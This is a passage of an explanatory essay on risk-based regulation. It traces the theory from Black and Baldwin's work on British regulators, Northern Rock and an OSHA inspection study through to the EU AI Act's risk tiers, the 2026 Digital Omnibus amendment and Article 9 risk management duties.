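# Risk-based regulation, from regulatory theory to the EU AI Act

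## How regulators came to rank firms by risk, 2000 to 2016

Risk-based regulation means giving more regulatory attention, or imposing heavier legal duties, where a firm, product or activity presents more risk. British regulators of banks, food, workplaces and pollution helped develop it in the early 2000s, as did regulators in countries such as Canada, Australia and Ireland. It has since spread to many other fields, including artificial intelligence, where the European Union adopted it in the AI Act of 2024. Much of the theory comes from Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, who studied how regulators used the approach and where it failed.

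In everyday speech hazard, risk and uncertainty mean much the same thing. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, keep them apart. A hazard is the built-in capacity of a substance, structure or activity to do harm. Risk is what the hazard may do to a particular target, taken together with how likely that is. A tank of petrol is the same hazard in a desert as beside a housing estate, but the risk differs. Regulators conventionally express the level of risk as a product:

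risk = probability of the harm × size of the harm

On this measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £10 million ranks equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing £1 million. The calculation requires a probability, but sometimes nobody has one, a situation the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty in 1921. This matters in practice because a regulator can score an uncertain danger as easily as a well-measured one, and the two scores look alike on paper.

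The label "risk-based" also covers three easily confused arrangements. In the first, all firms owe the same duties, but the regulator inspects some more often than others. In the second, the legislature sets different duties for different levels of risk. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) describes an example from environmental law in England and Wales, where some activities need a specialist licence, some a standard licence, and some only a notification. The AI Act also grades duties by risk. In the third, which scholars call "meta-regulation", the law requires firms to manage their own risks, and the regulator checks their systems for doing so instead of inspecting their operations directly. British health and safety regulation has worked partly in this way since the 1970s.

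A country can have one of these without the others, and they can conflict. Legislators usually choose the licensing tiers, so an agency may have to renew annual licences for activities that it would leave alone on the basis of its own risk analysis. Black and Baldwin write mainly about how regulators ration their attention.

### Britain's adoption and the common framework

The case for rationing enforcement is that regulators have more rules than they can enforce and more firms than they can visit; Britain's Health and Safety Executive could inspect a firm on average once every 14.5 years. Officials had always chosen which firms to visit, mostly without saying so. In 2005 the Hampton Review, a report to the Treasury on reducing administrative burdens, endorsed the risk frameworks that four agencies had already built and recommended that all regulators take a risk-based approach to enforcement.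 A 2007 statutory code made this a duty. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) reports that politicians also welcomed the approach as a way to curb public demand for regulation, and that some agencies told their own staff that following its procedures would protect them from blame.

No two of the resulting systems were identical, but Black and Baldwin found five elements in all of them. The regulator starts by identifying threats to its objectives, rather than starting from the rule book. It decides its risk appetite, meaning the kinds and levels of risk it will tolerate. It then assesses the inherent risk of each firm's activities and the quality of the firm's management and controls, including its compliance record. It turns this assessment into a score or rank. Some agencies used traffic-light ratings, while the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's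 financial regulator, had fifteen categories. Lastly, the regulator uses the scores or ranks to allocate inspectors, supervisors and often enforcement staff among firms.

A firm's score depends heavily on choices made within these steps. The Environment Agency for England and Wales gave the quality of management little weight, while Portugal's environmental regulator multiplied its management score by three to give firms a reason to improve. Most scores recorded only a firm's current risk, but Canada's banking regulator also made supervisors state the direction of change and the period over which they expected it.

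### Millco and Scatterco

Black and Baldwin use two imaginary companies to show that sending inspectors where the risk score is highest, as a framework of this kind seems to imply, can waste money. Millco presents 80 units of risk. It has one site and organised managers who are willing to take instruction, so £5,000 of enforcement work would reduce its risk to 20. Scatterco presents 90 units. It has many sites and disorganised managers who resist instruction, so the same £5,000 would reduce its risk only to 70.

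Spending the £5,000 at Millco would reduce risk by 60 units, at about £83 a unit. Spending it at Scatterco, which has the higher risk score, would reduce risk by 20 units, at £250 a unit. The two firms together present 170 units, so 110 would remain if the regulator chose Millco and 150 if it chose Scatterco. Ranking firms by their risk *r* can therefore give a different order from ranking them by Δ*r*/*c*, the reduction an intervention would achieve divided by its cost. The 2007 code leaned towards ranking by risk. It told regulators to "focus their greatest inspection effort" where a breach would be serious and non-compliance was likely, which on these figures points to Scatterco.

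Black and Baldwin advise against including a firm's amenability, meaning its likely responsiveness to the regulator, in its risk score. If resistance raises the score, the regulator spends money where it achieves least. If resistance lowers the score, firms learn that being difficult keeps inspectors away, and some dangerous firms drop down the list. When amenability is scored separately, the regulator still has to decide how much to focus on the largest risks and how much on those it can reduce most cheaply. Black and Baldwin do not think there is one right balance, and they expect it to vary with the risk and the politics.

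This approach has a practical limit, because the Millco calculation assumes that the regulator can predict what £5,000 will achieve. That is plausible for workplace accidents, where similar cases recur by the thousand, but close to guesswork for rare events at unusual firms. A well-run firm is also not necessarily cooperative, since some companies control their risks competently and still fight the regulator at every opportunity.

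### Responsiveness and the problem of controls

Black and Baldwin argue more broadly that regulators should be "really responsive" to five things: the behaviour, attitudes and culture of firms; the institutions around the regulator, including the politicians it answers to; the way different regulatory tools interact; the regime's own performance; and change. Tools can interfere with each other because a risk-based regulator depends on information from firms, which may stop volunteering it if the regulator also fines them heavily. Failing to respond to change can lead to "model myopia", in which officials keep scoring the dangers that the framework already lists and miss new ones. The Hampton Review itself had recommended a small element of random inspection as a check.

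Their most concrete evidence on performance comes from back-testing, in which a regulator compares old assessments, for instance from a year earlier, with what happened. Some regulators found that their supervisors were especially poor at judging management and controls, and routinely overrated them by about 30%. Suppose a firm's activities carry 100 units of inherent risk and a supervisor judges that its controls remove 65, giving the firm a score of 35. If the supervisor has overrated the controls by 30%, they remove only 50, so the firm's risk is 50, over 40% more than its score. One regulator reweighted its scores after discovering the bias.

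Regulators that rely on a firm's controls may overrate them. Firms also build these controls to protect profits and market share, while regulators have statutory aims. When the FSA required companies to show that they were treating customers fairly, some submitted customer satisfaction surveys as evidence. The FSA objected that customers could be satisfied with an unsuitable investment because they found these products hard to understand.

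### Low risks that do not stay low

A regulator that gives more attention to high risks must give less to lower ones, and most firms are at the bottom of the ranking. Black and Baldwin examined this neglected group in their 2012 articles, which grew out of a project with the four environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland. They point out that "low risk" in practice means low priority, so the label reflects the agency's resources as much as the danger.

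They split low risks along two lines. A risk may be inherently low, because the activity could not do intolerable harm even without controls, or it may be a net low risk, which is low only because of controls, as at a large pig farm with excellent management. A risk may also be stable or volatile, depending on whether it could change materially before the regulator next reviews it. A net low risk can rise when a good manager leaves.

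Small risks can also accumulate. One farm that washes out its milking parlour into a stream does little damage, but thousands of farms doing so can ruin a river. Whether the regulator notices depends on how it groups risks, which Black and Baldwin call bundling. If it scores each site separately instead of scoring the activity as a whole, it will see thousands of low risks rather than one very large one.

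To help agencies choose a response, they proposed a matrix called the GRID (Good Regulatory Intervention Design). It gives a suggested intensity of regulation for each combination of low-risk type and firm type.

| Type of firm | Inherent, stable | Net, stable | Inherent, may change or accumulate | Net, may change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well motivated, high capacity to comply | Low | Low | Low | Low |
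| Well motivated, low capacity | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less motivated, high capacity | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less motivated, low capacity | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Treatment depends heavily on a firm's attitude. A willing and capable firm gets light treatment in every column, including the one where only its good management prevents serious harm to the public. Given what back-testing had shown about supervisors' judgement of management, that top right-hand cell looks optimistic. The paper accepts that agencies lack the resources to examine each low-risk site closely, and suggests giving whole sectors a default classification that local officers can depart from if they give reasons.

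### Choosing risks as a political act

By 2016 the two scholars had turned to how regulators decide which dangers to list in the first place. They argue that identifying and ranking risks involves "inescapably normative and political choices", and they sort the influences on those choices into three groups: officials' theories, the agency's operational constraints, and its need to keep political and public support.

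Their examples support the claim. Before the financial crisis, supervisors followed orthodox economics and looked at the soundness of each bank, without recognising the danger from connections between banks. Licence fees fund environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland, and higher-risk sites pay more, so an agency that lowers a site's risk rating cuts its own income. The safety and environmental regulators had different mandates, so they had given different priorities to the Buncefield petrol depot in England, where a vapour cloud exploded in 2005.

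The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, published a definition of regulatory failure based on how much money consumers lost. A loss under £30 million did not count as a failure, and a loss over £150 million did. Between those amounts, the answer depended on who had lost the money. The FCA also gave less weight to many people losing £100 each than to fewer people losing £3,000 each, even when the totals were the same. That choice is a defensible judgement about fairness, which no measurement of probability or size could settle, but a regulator makes it harder to contest by presenting it as the output of a technical model.

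Some rankings are still better than others, because once someone has decided which harms count and for how much, there are facts about which firms are likely to cause them. Baldwin and Black want agencies to disclose what drives their priorities, but they do not oppose risk-based regulation.

### Northern Rock

The best-documented failure of risk-based regulation in Britain is Northern Rock, a former building society that had expanded quickly by borrowing on wholesale money markets, while its rivals relied more on deposits. In February 2006 an FSA panel reviewed the bank and decided that it merited the lightest supervision. The panel extended the period between major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). In September 2007 the Bank of England had to rescue Northern Rock as lender of last resort. Depositors then ran on the bank, and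 the government eventually nationalised it, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*.

The FSA had its internal auditors examine its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and published a summary of their report in March 2008. The auditors found that until February 2007 the bank's supervisors sat in teams that dealt mainly with insurers, and that the FSA kept no formal records of key meetings. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held only eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank over the period examined, none in 2005 and five on a single day, and that Northern Rock was the only "high impact" firm without a programme for reducing its risks.

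Two of the findings concern the framework as well as the people running it. FSA procedure did not require supervisors to give the panel any developed financial analysis, so the panel saw no comparison of the bank's funding, margins and growth targets with those of its peers. The CFO notes that nothing required anyone to reconsider the level of scrutiny when circumstances changed. In the terms of the 2012 articles, the FSA treated a volatile risk as a stable one. By giving a fast-growing bank a longer review cycle, the FSA assumed that little would change between reviews, and it did so without the analysis that might have led it to decide otherwise.

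It is harder to say how much of this counts against risk-based regulation itself. The auditors could not give assurance that the FSA had applied its risk framework properly to Northern Rock, which suggests bad execution. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the supervision had been unacceptable but said its effect on the outcome was "impossible to judge". That is self-serving but probably true, since closer supervision could not have reopened the money markets. Black and Baldwin add that banks in Canada and Australia, whose supervisors also used well-developed risk-based systems, came through the crisis far better. The episode seems to support the narrower conclusion that a light-touch rating is dangerous when nobody has to revisit it.

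### A randomised test of targeting

Evidence in favour of ranking by risk comes from American workplaces. From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. It put roughly the 3,500 with the worst rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on their list, so software chose at random which ones to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to compare workplaces that the software had picked with similar ones that it had passed over.

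Their randomised sample covers the lists for 2001 to 2010 in 29 states and contains 16,141 listings, with each workplace counted once for every year it appeared. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This result counters the research Black and Baldwin cited in 2012, which suggested that inspections can do little for compliance.

The researchers then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections at better-chosen workplaces. They used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would suffer and how many an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as the actual programme did, and inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have been nearly as effective. Either approach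 would have been worth up to $850 million to society over the decade.

These two rules are the Millco and Scatterco rules, tested on real workplaces. As the theory predicts, the Millco rule does better, but only slightly. Most of the gain came from replacing past injury records with forecasts of future injuries, and a regulator could make that change without measuring amenability. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) acknowledge in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that a firm may find it hard to see why an opaque algorithm selected it.

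The gains from better targeting are estimates, since OSHA never used the new lists. To check them, Johnson and colleagues trained their models only on data from 2001 to 2006, applied the models to the lists of 2007 to 2010, and found similar benefits. A harder problem is that employers report their own injuries. An inspection might prompt a firm to keep fuller records, which would hide some of the benefit, or to report fewer injuries to avoid another visit, which would exaggerate it. The researchers focused on injuries that cost workers days off, which are less likely to be misreported.

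Serious injuries are also common enough that OSHA received tens of thousands of reports a year, which it could use to learn which workplaces were dangerous. It could use its inspection lottery to measure what inspections achieved. The FSA had nothing comparable for bank collapses, so it had no similar way to test its scores before relying on them.

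## The four tiers of the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a general law on artificial intelligence that graded duties by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline kept by the Parliament's research service, lists three levels in the proposal: unacceptable risk, high risk and limited risk. Systems outside these levels got no special rules, and the Commission counts them as a fourth tier when it draws the scheme as a pyramid. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed a pyramid with five levels in 2019, although the resemblance does not prove that the European Commission borrowed from it.

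The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made several changes to the proposal, including adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Most of them fall on the provider, who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally. If a software firm sells a recruitment tool to a supermarket, the firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer.

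### How a system gets its tier

A system's tier depends mostly on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text with the changes marked. Under that text, a provider can classify a system in six steps.

1. Check the banned practices in Article 5. There are nine, including social scoring, predicting crime purely from a person's profile or personality, and inferring emotions at work or in schools other than for medical or safety reasons. Several bans have conditions. A manipulative system, for example, is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
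2. Check whether the system belongs to a regulated product. Under Article 6(1) it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. AI for robot-assisted surgery is an example.
3. Check Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. These uses are also high-risk.
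4. If Annex III covers the system, check the exemption in Article 6(3). A system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their performance at work.
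5. Whatever the result so far, check the transparency duties in Article 50. Chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Other rules require labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on generated content.
6. If none of these provisions applies, the Act imposes no specific duties. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

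Article 5 does not ban a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the tool is not part of a regulated product, but the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The provider cannot claim an exemption on the grounds that the tool only prepares the recruiter's decision, because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. A tool that only finds duplicate applications would probably qualify for the exemption. If the ranking tool also interviews applicants by chat, its provider must meet the transparency duties as well as the high-risk ones.

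A furniture shop's customer chatbot is subject only to the transparency rules. If a bank used the same chatbot to assess whether customers could repay a loan, those rules would still apply, but the chatbot would also be high-risk. A spam filter triggers no specific rules at any of the six steps.

The Act uses the conventional definition of risk, but a provider can find its system's tier without estimating the probability or severity of harm. A CV-ranking tool is high-risk whether a small business or a multinational uses it, and whether it works well or badly. The regulators Black and Baldwin describe scored individual firms, whereas the EU's legislators judged each kind of use in advance and wrote the results into lists. The exemption comes closest to an individual assessment, but it too depends mostly on four listed conditions.

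### Duties and fines

| Tier | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Nobody may market or use a system for the practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | 2 February 2025 for eight practices, 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| High-risk | Providers: risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers: use according to the instructions, with human oversight | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
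| Transparency | Tell people about chatbots and deepfakes, and mark generated content | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026, with four more months to mark the output of older systems |
| Everything else | No specific duties | None specific to the tier | None |

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended Article 99, shows that the top fine did not change in 2026. The middle level of fines covers breaches of providers' and deployers' duties and, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, of the transparency duties. For a large company, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million for a banned practice, and up to €30 million for either breaking a high-risk duty or failing to disclose a chatbot, so the maximum fines follow the risk tiers only roughly. The actual penalty should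 reflect the circumstances, and the Act requires member states to consider the economic viability of smaller firms.

### How many systems are high-risk

The total cost of the Act depends on what share of AI systems fall into the high-risk tier, and that share was disputed from the start. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an argument between Commission staff and Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller's cost estimate included a quality management system, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. The staff had left this out because they believed most AI companies already had one. Mueller said the debate rested on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

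In the best-known attempt to measure that fraction, *AI Act* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI sorted more than 100 AI systems used in business. Its *Trustworthy AI* reports that 18% were clearly high-risk and 42% clearly low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share of this sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Even 18% is above the 5 to 15% usually quoted as the Commission's 2021 estimate.

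The sample is a weak guide to the whole market, though. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* warns that most of the systems come from industry and that the data are skewed towards Germany. The researchers also classified the systems in 2023 without considering the Article 6(3) exemption, which would move some of them out of the high-risk tier. Some cases were unclear only because the researchers lacked information that a company classifying its own product would have.

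The law itself made other cases unclear, and the exemption has added new terms to interpret. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. In comments on a draft, DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, still wanted clearer definitions of "safety component", "material influence" and other terms that determine a system's tier.

A larger study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, was funded by the Bavarian digital ministry and used a language model to classify 628 German AI start-ups. It concludes that the Act affects more of the German AI industry than people often assume. However, it classifies each company by its riskiest use of AI, so a start-up with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones counts as high-risk. This method will tend to give a higher high-risk share than counting systems would.

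### Whether the tiers are risk-based

Even in 2021, industry mostly criticised the Act's boundaries. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies, called the focus on high-risk cases appropriate but wanted a more precise scope. The law professor Martin Ebers makes a more basic criticism. He favours risk-based regulation but thinks the Act often fails to deliver it. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he objects that the Act classifies typical uses in advance instead of assessing each system. Its lists can catch a harmless tool such as the duplicate finder, and the provider must then show that the exemption applies. They can also miss risky systems. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may affect their mental health, but it may avoid the high-risk tier if it is not legally a medical device.

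Ebers also finds little evidence behind the lists. The Commission admitted in its impact assessment that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and Council later added entries with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". The complaint about evidence seems fair, but the conclusion goes further than it needs to. A political choice can still have good reasons behind it, and it is not arbitrary to worry more about software that decides who gets a job than about software that sorts email.

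Ebers also complains that the Act considers harms without weighing benefits. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. A hospital might want an opaque diagnostic system because it is more accurate than a transparent one, and he thinks the AI Act leaves it unclear whether the accuracy could justify the opacity. But he overstates the general point. When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to consider the size and likelihood of the benefits. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public must consider the harm that would result from not using it. However, a provider cannot move its own system into a lower tier by arguing that the system is beneficial.

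Ebers acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, and states that the views are his own. The funding is a reason for some caution about his case for lighter treatment, but less so about his claim that the Act neglects certain risky systems, because addressing that would mean more regulation.

Ebers cites the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who argue that violations of fundamental rights cannot simply be ranked from trivial to serious. In their view, an activity either violates a right or does not. Risk analysis also tends to measure effects on society as a whole, so it may allow a grave injustice to one person because the average effect is small.

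This objection is not decisive, because a low tier does not give anyone permission to violate rights. Data protection law and EU rules against discrimination still apply to systems in every tier. The tiers determine who must take extra precautions before anything goes wrong, and legislators have to set priorities unless they want to impose the same precautions on all software. The objection has more force against relying on the tiers alone, since the Act itself gives individuals few rights beyond complaining to an authority and asking for an explanation of certain decisions.

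Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, explains the tiers by their economic purpose. Paul concludes from documents and expert interviews that the Commission used risk analysis to divide up an uncertain field in pursuit of a common European AI market. By banning a few uses and promising tight control of others, the Commission could present European AI as advanced and trustworthy. This reading fits the Act, whose first article begins with the aim of improving the internal market. It also fits the Act's legal basis, since the EU passed the law under its market powers because it has no general power to harmonise human rights protection. But a list made to build a market could still contain the right uses, so Paul's account is better evidence of why the Commission wanted tiers than of whether they are well chosen.

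The main argument for fixed lists is that they are predictable. A company can look up its tier before it builds anything, and competitors selling the same kind of tool should get the same answer. Individual assessment could be more precise, but providers would have a strong incentive to rate their own systems low-risk. Regulators would have to judge each provider's controls, the task at which some supervisors had done especially badly in back-testing. The lists largely avoid that problem because good controls do not normally move a system into a lower tier. But they are predictable only if companies can tell what is on them, and appliedAI's large unclear group suggests that this is often hard.

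Fixed lists can also go out of date, so Article 7 lets the Commission amend Annex III without a full legislative procedure. It may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if overall protection does not fall. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, such as how widely people use a system, whether those affected can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome, which amounts to a risk assessment of a whole category. A danger outside the eight areas would still require new legislation, which is a serious limit because AI changes rapidly. Ebers thinks that powers of this kind could bring the Act closer to a genuine risk-based approach.

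### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The first amendment kept the four tiers but changed the timetable and some of the tiers' contents. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national bodies that would oversee them were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. It is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties had been due to start.

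Annex III duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and Annex I duties on 2 August 2028, twelve months later. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that has lawfully marketed a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in the autumn of 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline already set in the European Union's original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024).

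The omnibus also made the law stricter. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The legality of a general image generator can therefore depend on its safeguards, whereas the tier of a CV-ranking tool does not. In Black and Baldwin's terms, an image generator with good filters is a net low risk, but its status could change if users learned to evade the filters and the provider did nothing.

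Parliament and the Council rejected a simplification proposed by the Commission, which would have stopped requiring providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption to register their systems in an EU database. These providers must still register, but the procedure is simpler. Registration gives authorities a way to find companies that have exempted themselves.

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the wider deregulation campaign too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has bought time without fixing its excessive demands on high-risk systems. That is a reasonable description of the core requirements, which are almost unchanged, but it does not fit the new bans or the treatment of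 machinery.

The omnibus moved machinery to a section of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. To spare manufacturers two overlapping regimes, the Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which does not yet contain equivalent AI-specific duties. Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages, and they argue that technical standards cannot make up for protections missing from the law.

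The Commission has until August 2028 to transfer the safeguards. The high-risk duties for other Annex I products don't start until then either, so workers lose little if the replacement rules are complete and apply on time. If they are late or weaker, an AI safety system in a forklift truck could face lighter requirements than one in a toy.

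## The duty to manage risk in high-risk systems: Schuett's 2023 analysis and the final law

The tiers determine which AI systems are high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system, and this requirement largely determines how much risk the AI system may still present when it reaches the market. Article 9 is a form of meta-regulation because the provider manages its own risks.

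In 2023 the legal scholar Jonas Schuett published one of the first close readings of the article. He found only one earlier paper that analysed parts of it. The Act was still a draft, so he worked from the Commission's proposal and the changes the Council and Parliament had suggested, and he accepted that later changes might make some of his analysis obsolete. He interpreted each phrase by its wording, its place in the law, its purpose and its drafting history.

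Schuett saw Article 9 as a backstop to the other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. In his view, the Act is based on the assumption that some risks will remain even when a provider meets all of these requirements. For example, a recruitment tool could have good training data and a human reviewer and still steer employers away from people who have taken career breaks. Article 9 requires the provider to look for such risks and take further measures against them.

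### The risk management loop

The draft named the steps of this process but did not define most of its terms. Schuett took many of his definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, and found that the process closely resembled the one in the guide:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse.
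3. Evaluate whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, record the decision and finish.
4. If it is not, take measures to reduce it.
5. Reassess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after those measures, and repeat step 4 if necessary.
6. If no measure can make the residual risk acceptable, stop developing and deploying the system.

Schuett defines a risk as "known" if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen. This depends on what the provider could learn with reasonable effort, so a relevant entry in a public database of AI incidents is enough to make a risk known. A risk is "foreseeable" if the harm has not yet happened but someone could already identify it.

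The second definition does not specify when a provider may stop looking for risks. Schuett suggested as a rule of thumb that the greater a risk's potential impact, the more effort the provider must put into foreseeing it. A provider should find it extremely difficult to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. The rule is sensible but slightly circular, since a provider needs some idea of a danger before it can decide how hard to search for it. In practice, the provider would probably have to judge by the setting, and search harder if its system controls a power grid than if it marks homework.

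The draft required the risk management process to run throughout a system's life but did not specify how often it should be repeated. Schuett considered two rounds the minimum, one during development and one before deployment. The final text also requires "regular systematic review and updating", so two rounds are unlikely to be enough for a system that stays on sale for years.

### A chatbot that produces toxic text

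Schuett illustrates the measures with a language model that produces toxic text. Suppose that this model runs a recruitment tool that interviews job applicants by chat, and that the provider will tolerate at most one abusive reply in 10,000. In the first test it finds 50. (These figures are invented.)

The provider must start with the design. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples, might reduce the number to eight. The provider must then add controls for whatever the design could not eliminate. A filter that checks each reply before the applicant sees it might reduce the number to one. Lastly, the provider must give employers adequate information and, where appropriate, training, so that recruiters know what can still go wrong and can offer an applicant a human interviewer. The provider cannot skip straight to a warning, because on Schuett's reading a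 residual risk is acceptable only if the provider has taken every step to the required standard.

Testing helps the provider choose between these measures. A toxicity classifier, software that scores text for abuse, can show which questions provoke the worst replies. Tests must also show that the system performs consistently. A model that behaves well in formal English may behave badly when applicants write in slang that was rare in its training data, a problem called distributional shift. Schuett argued that the provider may pay someone else to run the tests, as long as it remains responsible for the result.

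The draft required testing against "preliminarily defined" metrics and thresholds. Schuett presumed that "preliminarily" allowed for metrics that later turn out to be unsuitable. The final text instead says "prior defined", which emphasizes setting the threshold before testing and makes it harder to relax after seeing the results. But Article 9 does not specify whether the threshold should be one abusive reply in 1,000, one in 10,000 or one in a million.

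### How much residual risk is acceptable

Schuett thought providers urgently needed guidance to fill this gap. Guide 51 defines an acceptable risk as one that is accepted in a given context based on society's current values, which gives a provider little help. He argued that providers must weigh risks against benefits and cannot simply apply their own risk appetite, because the Act protects other people. They must judge each hazard separately and then all of them together, since several tolerable risks may add up to an intolerable one. Reducing some risks can also increase others. For example, checking a recruitment tool for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which intrudes on their privacy.

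The draft required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, considered this unworkable as a test of acceptable risk. A provider can almost always do more to reduce risk, so the test has no clear stopping point. They preferred a reasonableness standard, as did the European Parliament.

Legislators narrowed the duty only in part. Providers now have to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and must reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible". Parliament also wanted an explicit reasonableness test for the residual risk, but the final text requires only that it be "judged to be acceptable".

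Lawyers have since read this wording in different ways. Some think it allows a cost-benefit test, under which a provider may stop adding safeguards when the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to a principle from safety regulation called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ALARP, a provider must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Read literally, "technically feasible" would make cost irrelevant. The table applies the three tests to an imaginary design change that would prevent €200,000 of expected harm.

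| Test | Change costs €150,000 | Change costs €300,000 | Change costs €5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP | Required | Probably required | Not required |
| Technical feasibility alone | Required | Required | Required |

Supporters of the cost-benefit test point out that legislators dropped "as far as possible" and that the Act aims to support innovation. The first argument is weak, because "technically feasible" is hardly more lenient than "possible". The article's references to "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them support the test better. ALARP probably fits the whole text best, since it gives weight to the strict wording without requiring absurd spending.

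Lawyers also disagree about whether a system's usefulness can justify its residual risk. The high-risk tier can include AI in medical devices and recreational boats, and many people would accept more risk from a scanner that detects cancer than from a boat's autopilot. Schuett assumed that benefits count when judging whether a risk is acceptable, but Ebers has argued that the final Act generally leaves no room for weighing benefits against risks. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the earliest of these duties does not start until December 2027.

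None of the three tests works well for fundamental rights, because there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on discrimination. Providers can also choose whichever measure of fairness gives their product the best score. British supervisors tended to overrate the controls of the firms they oversaw, and under Article 9 the provider makes the first judgement of its own system, which it has a stronger reason to overrate. Requiring providers to explain their choice of metrics in writing would help, but authorities would still need the expertise to challenge the explanation.

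### How the final law differs from the draft

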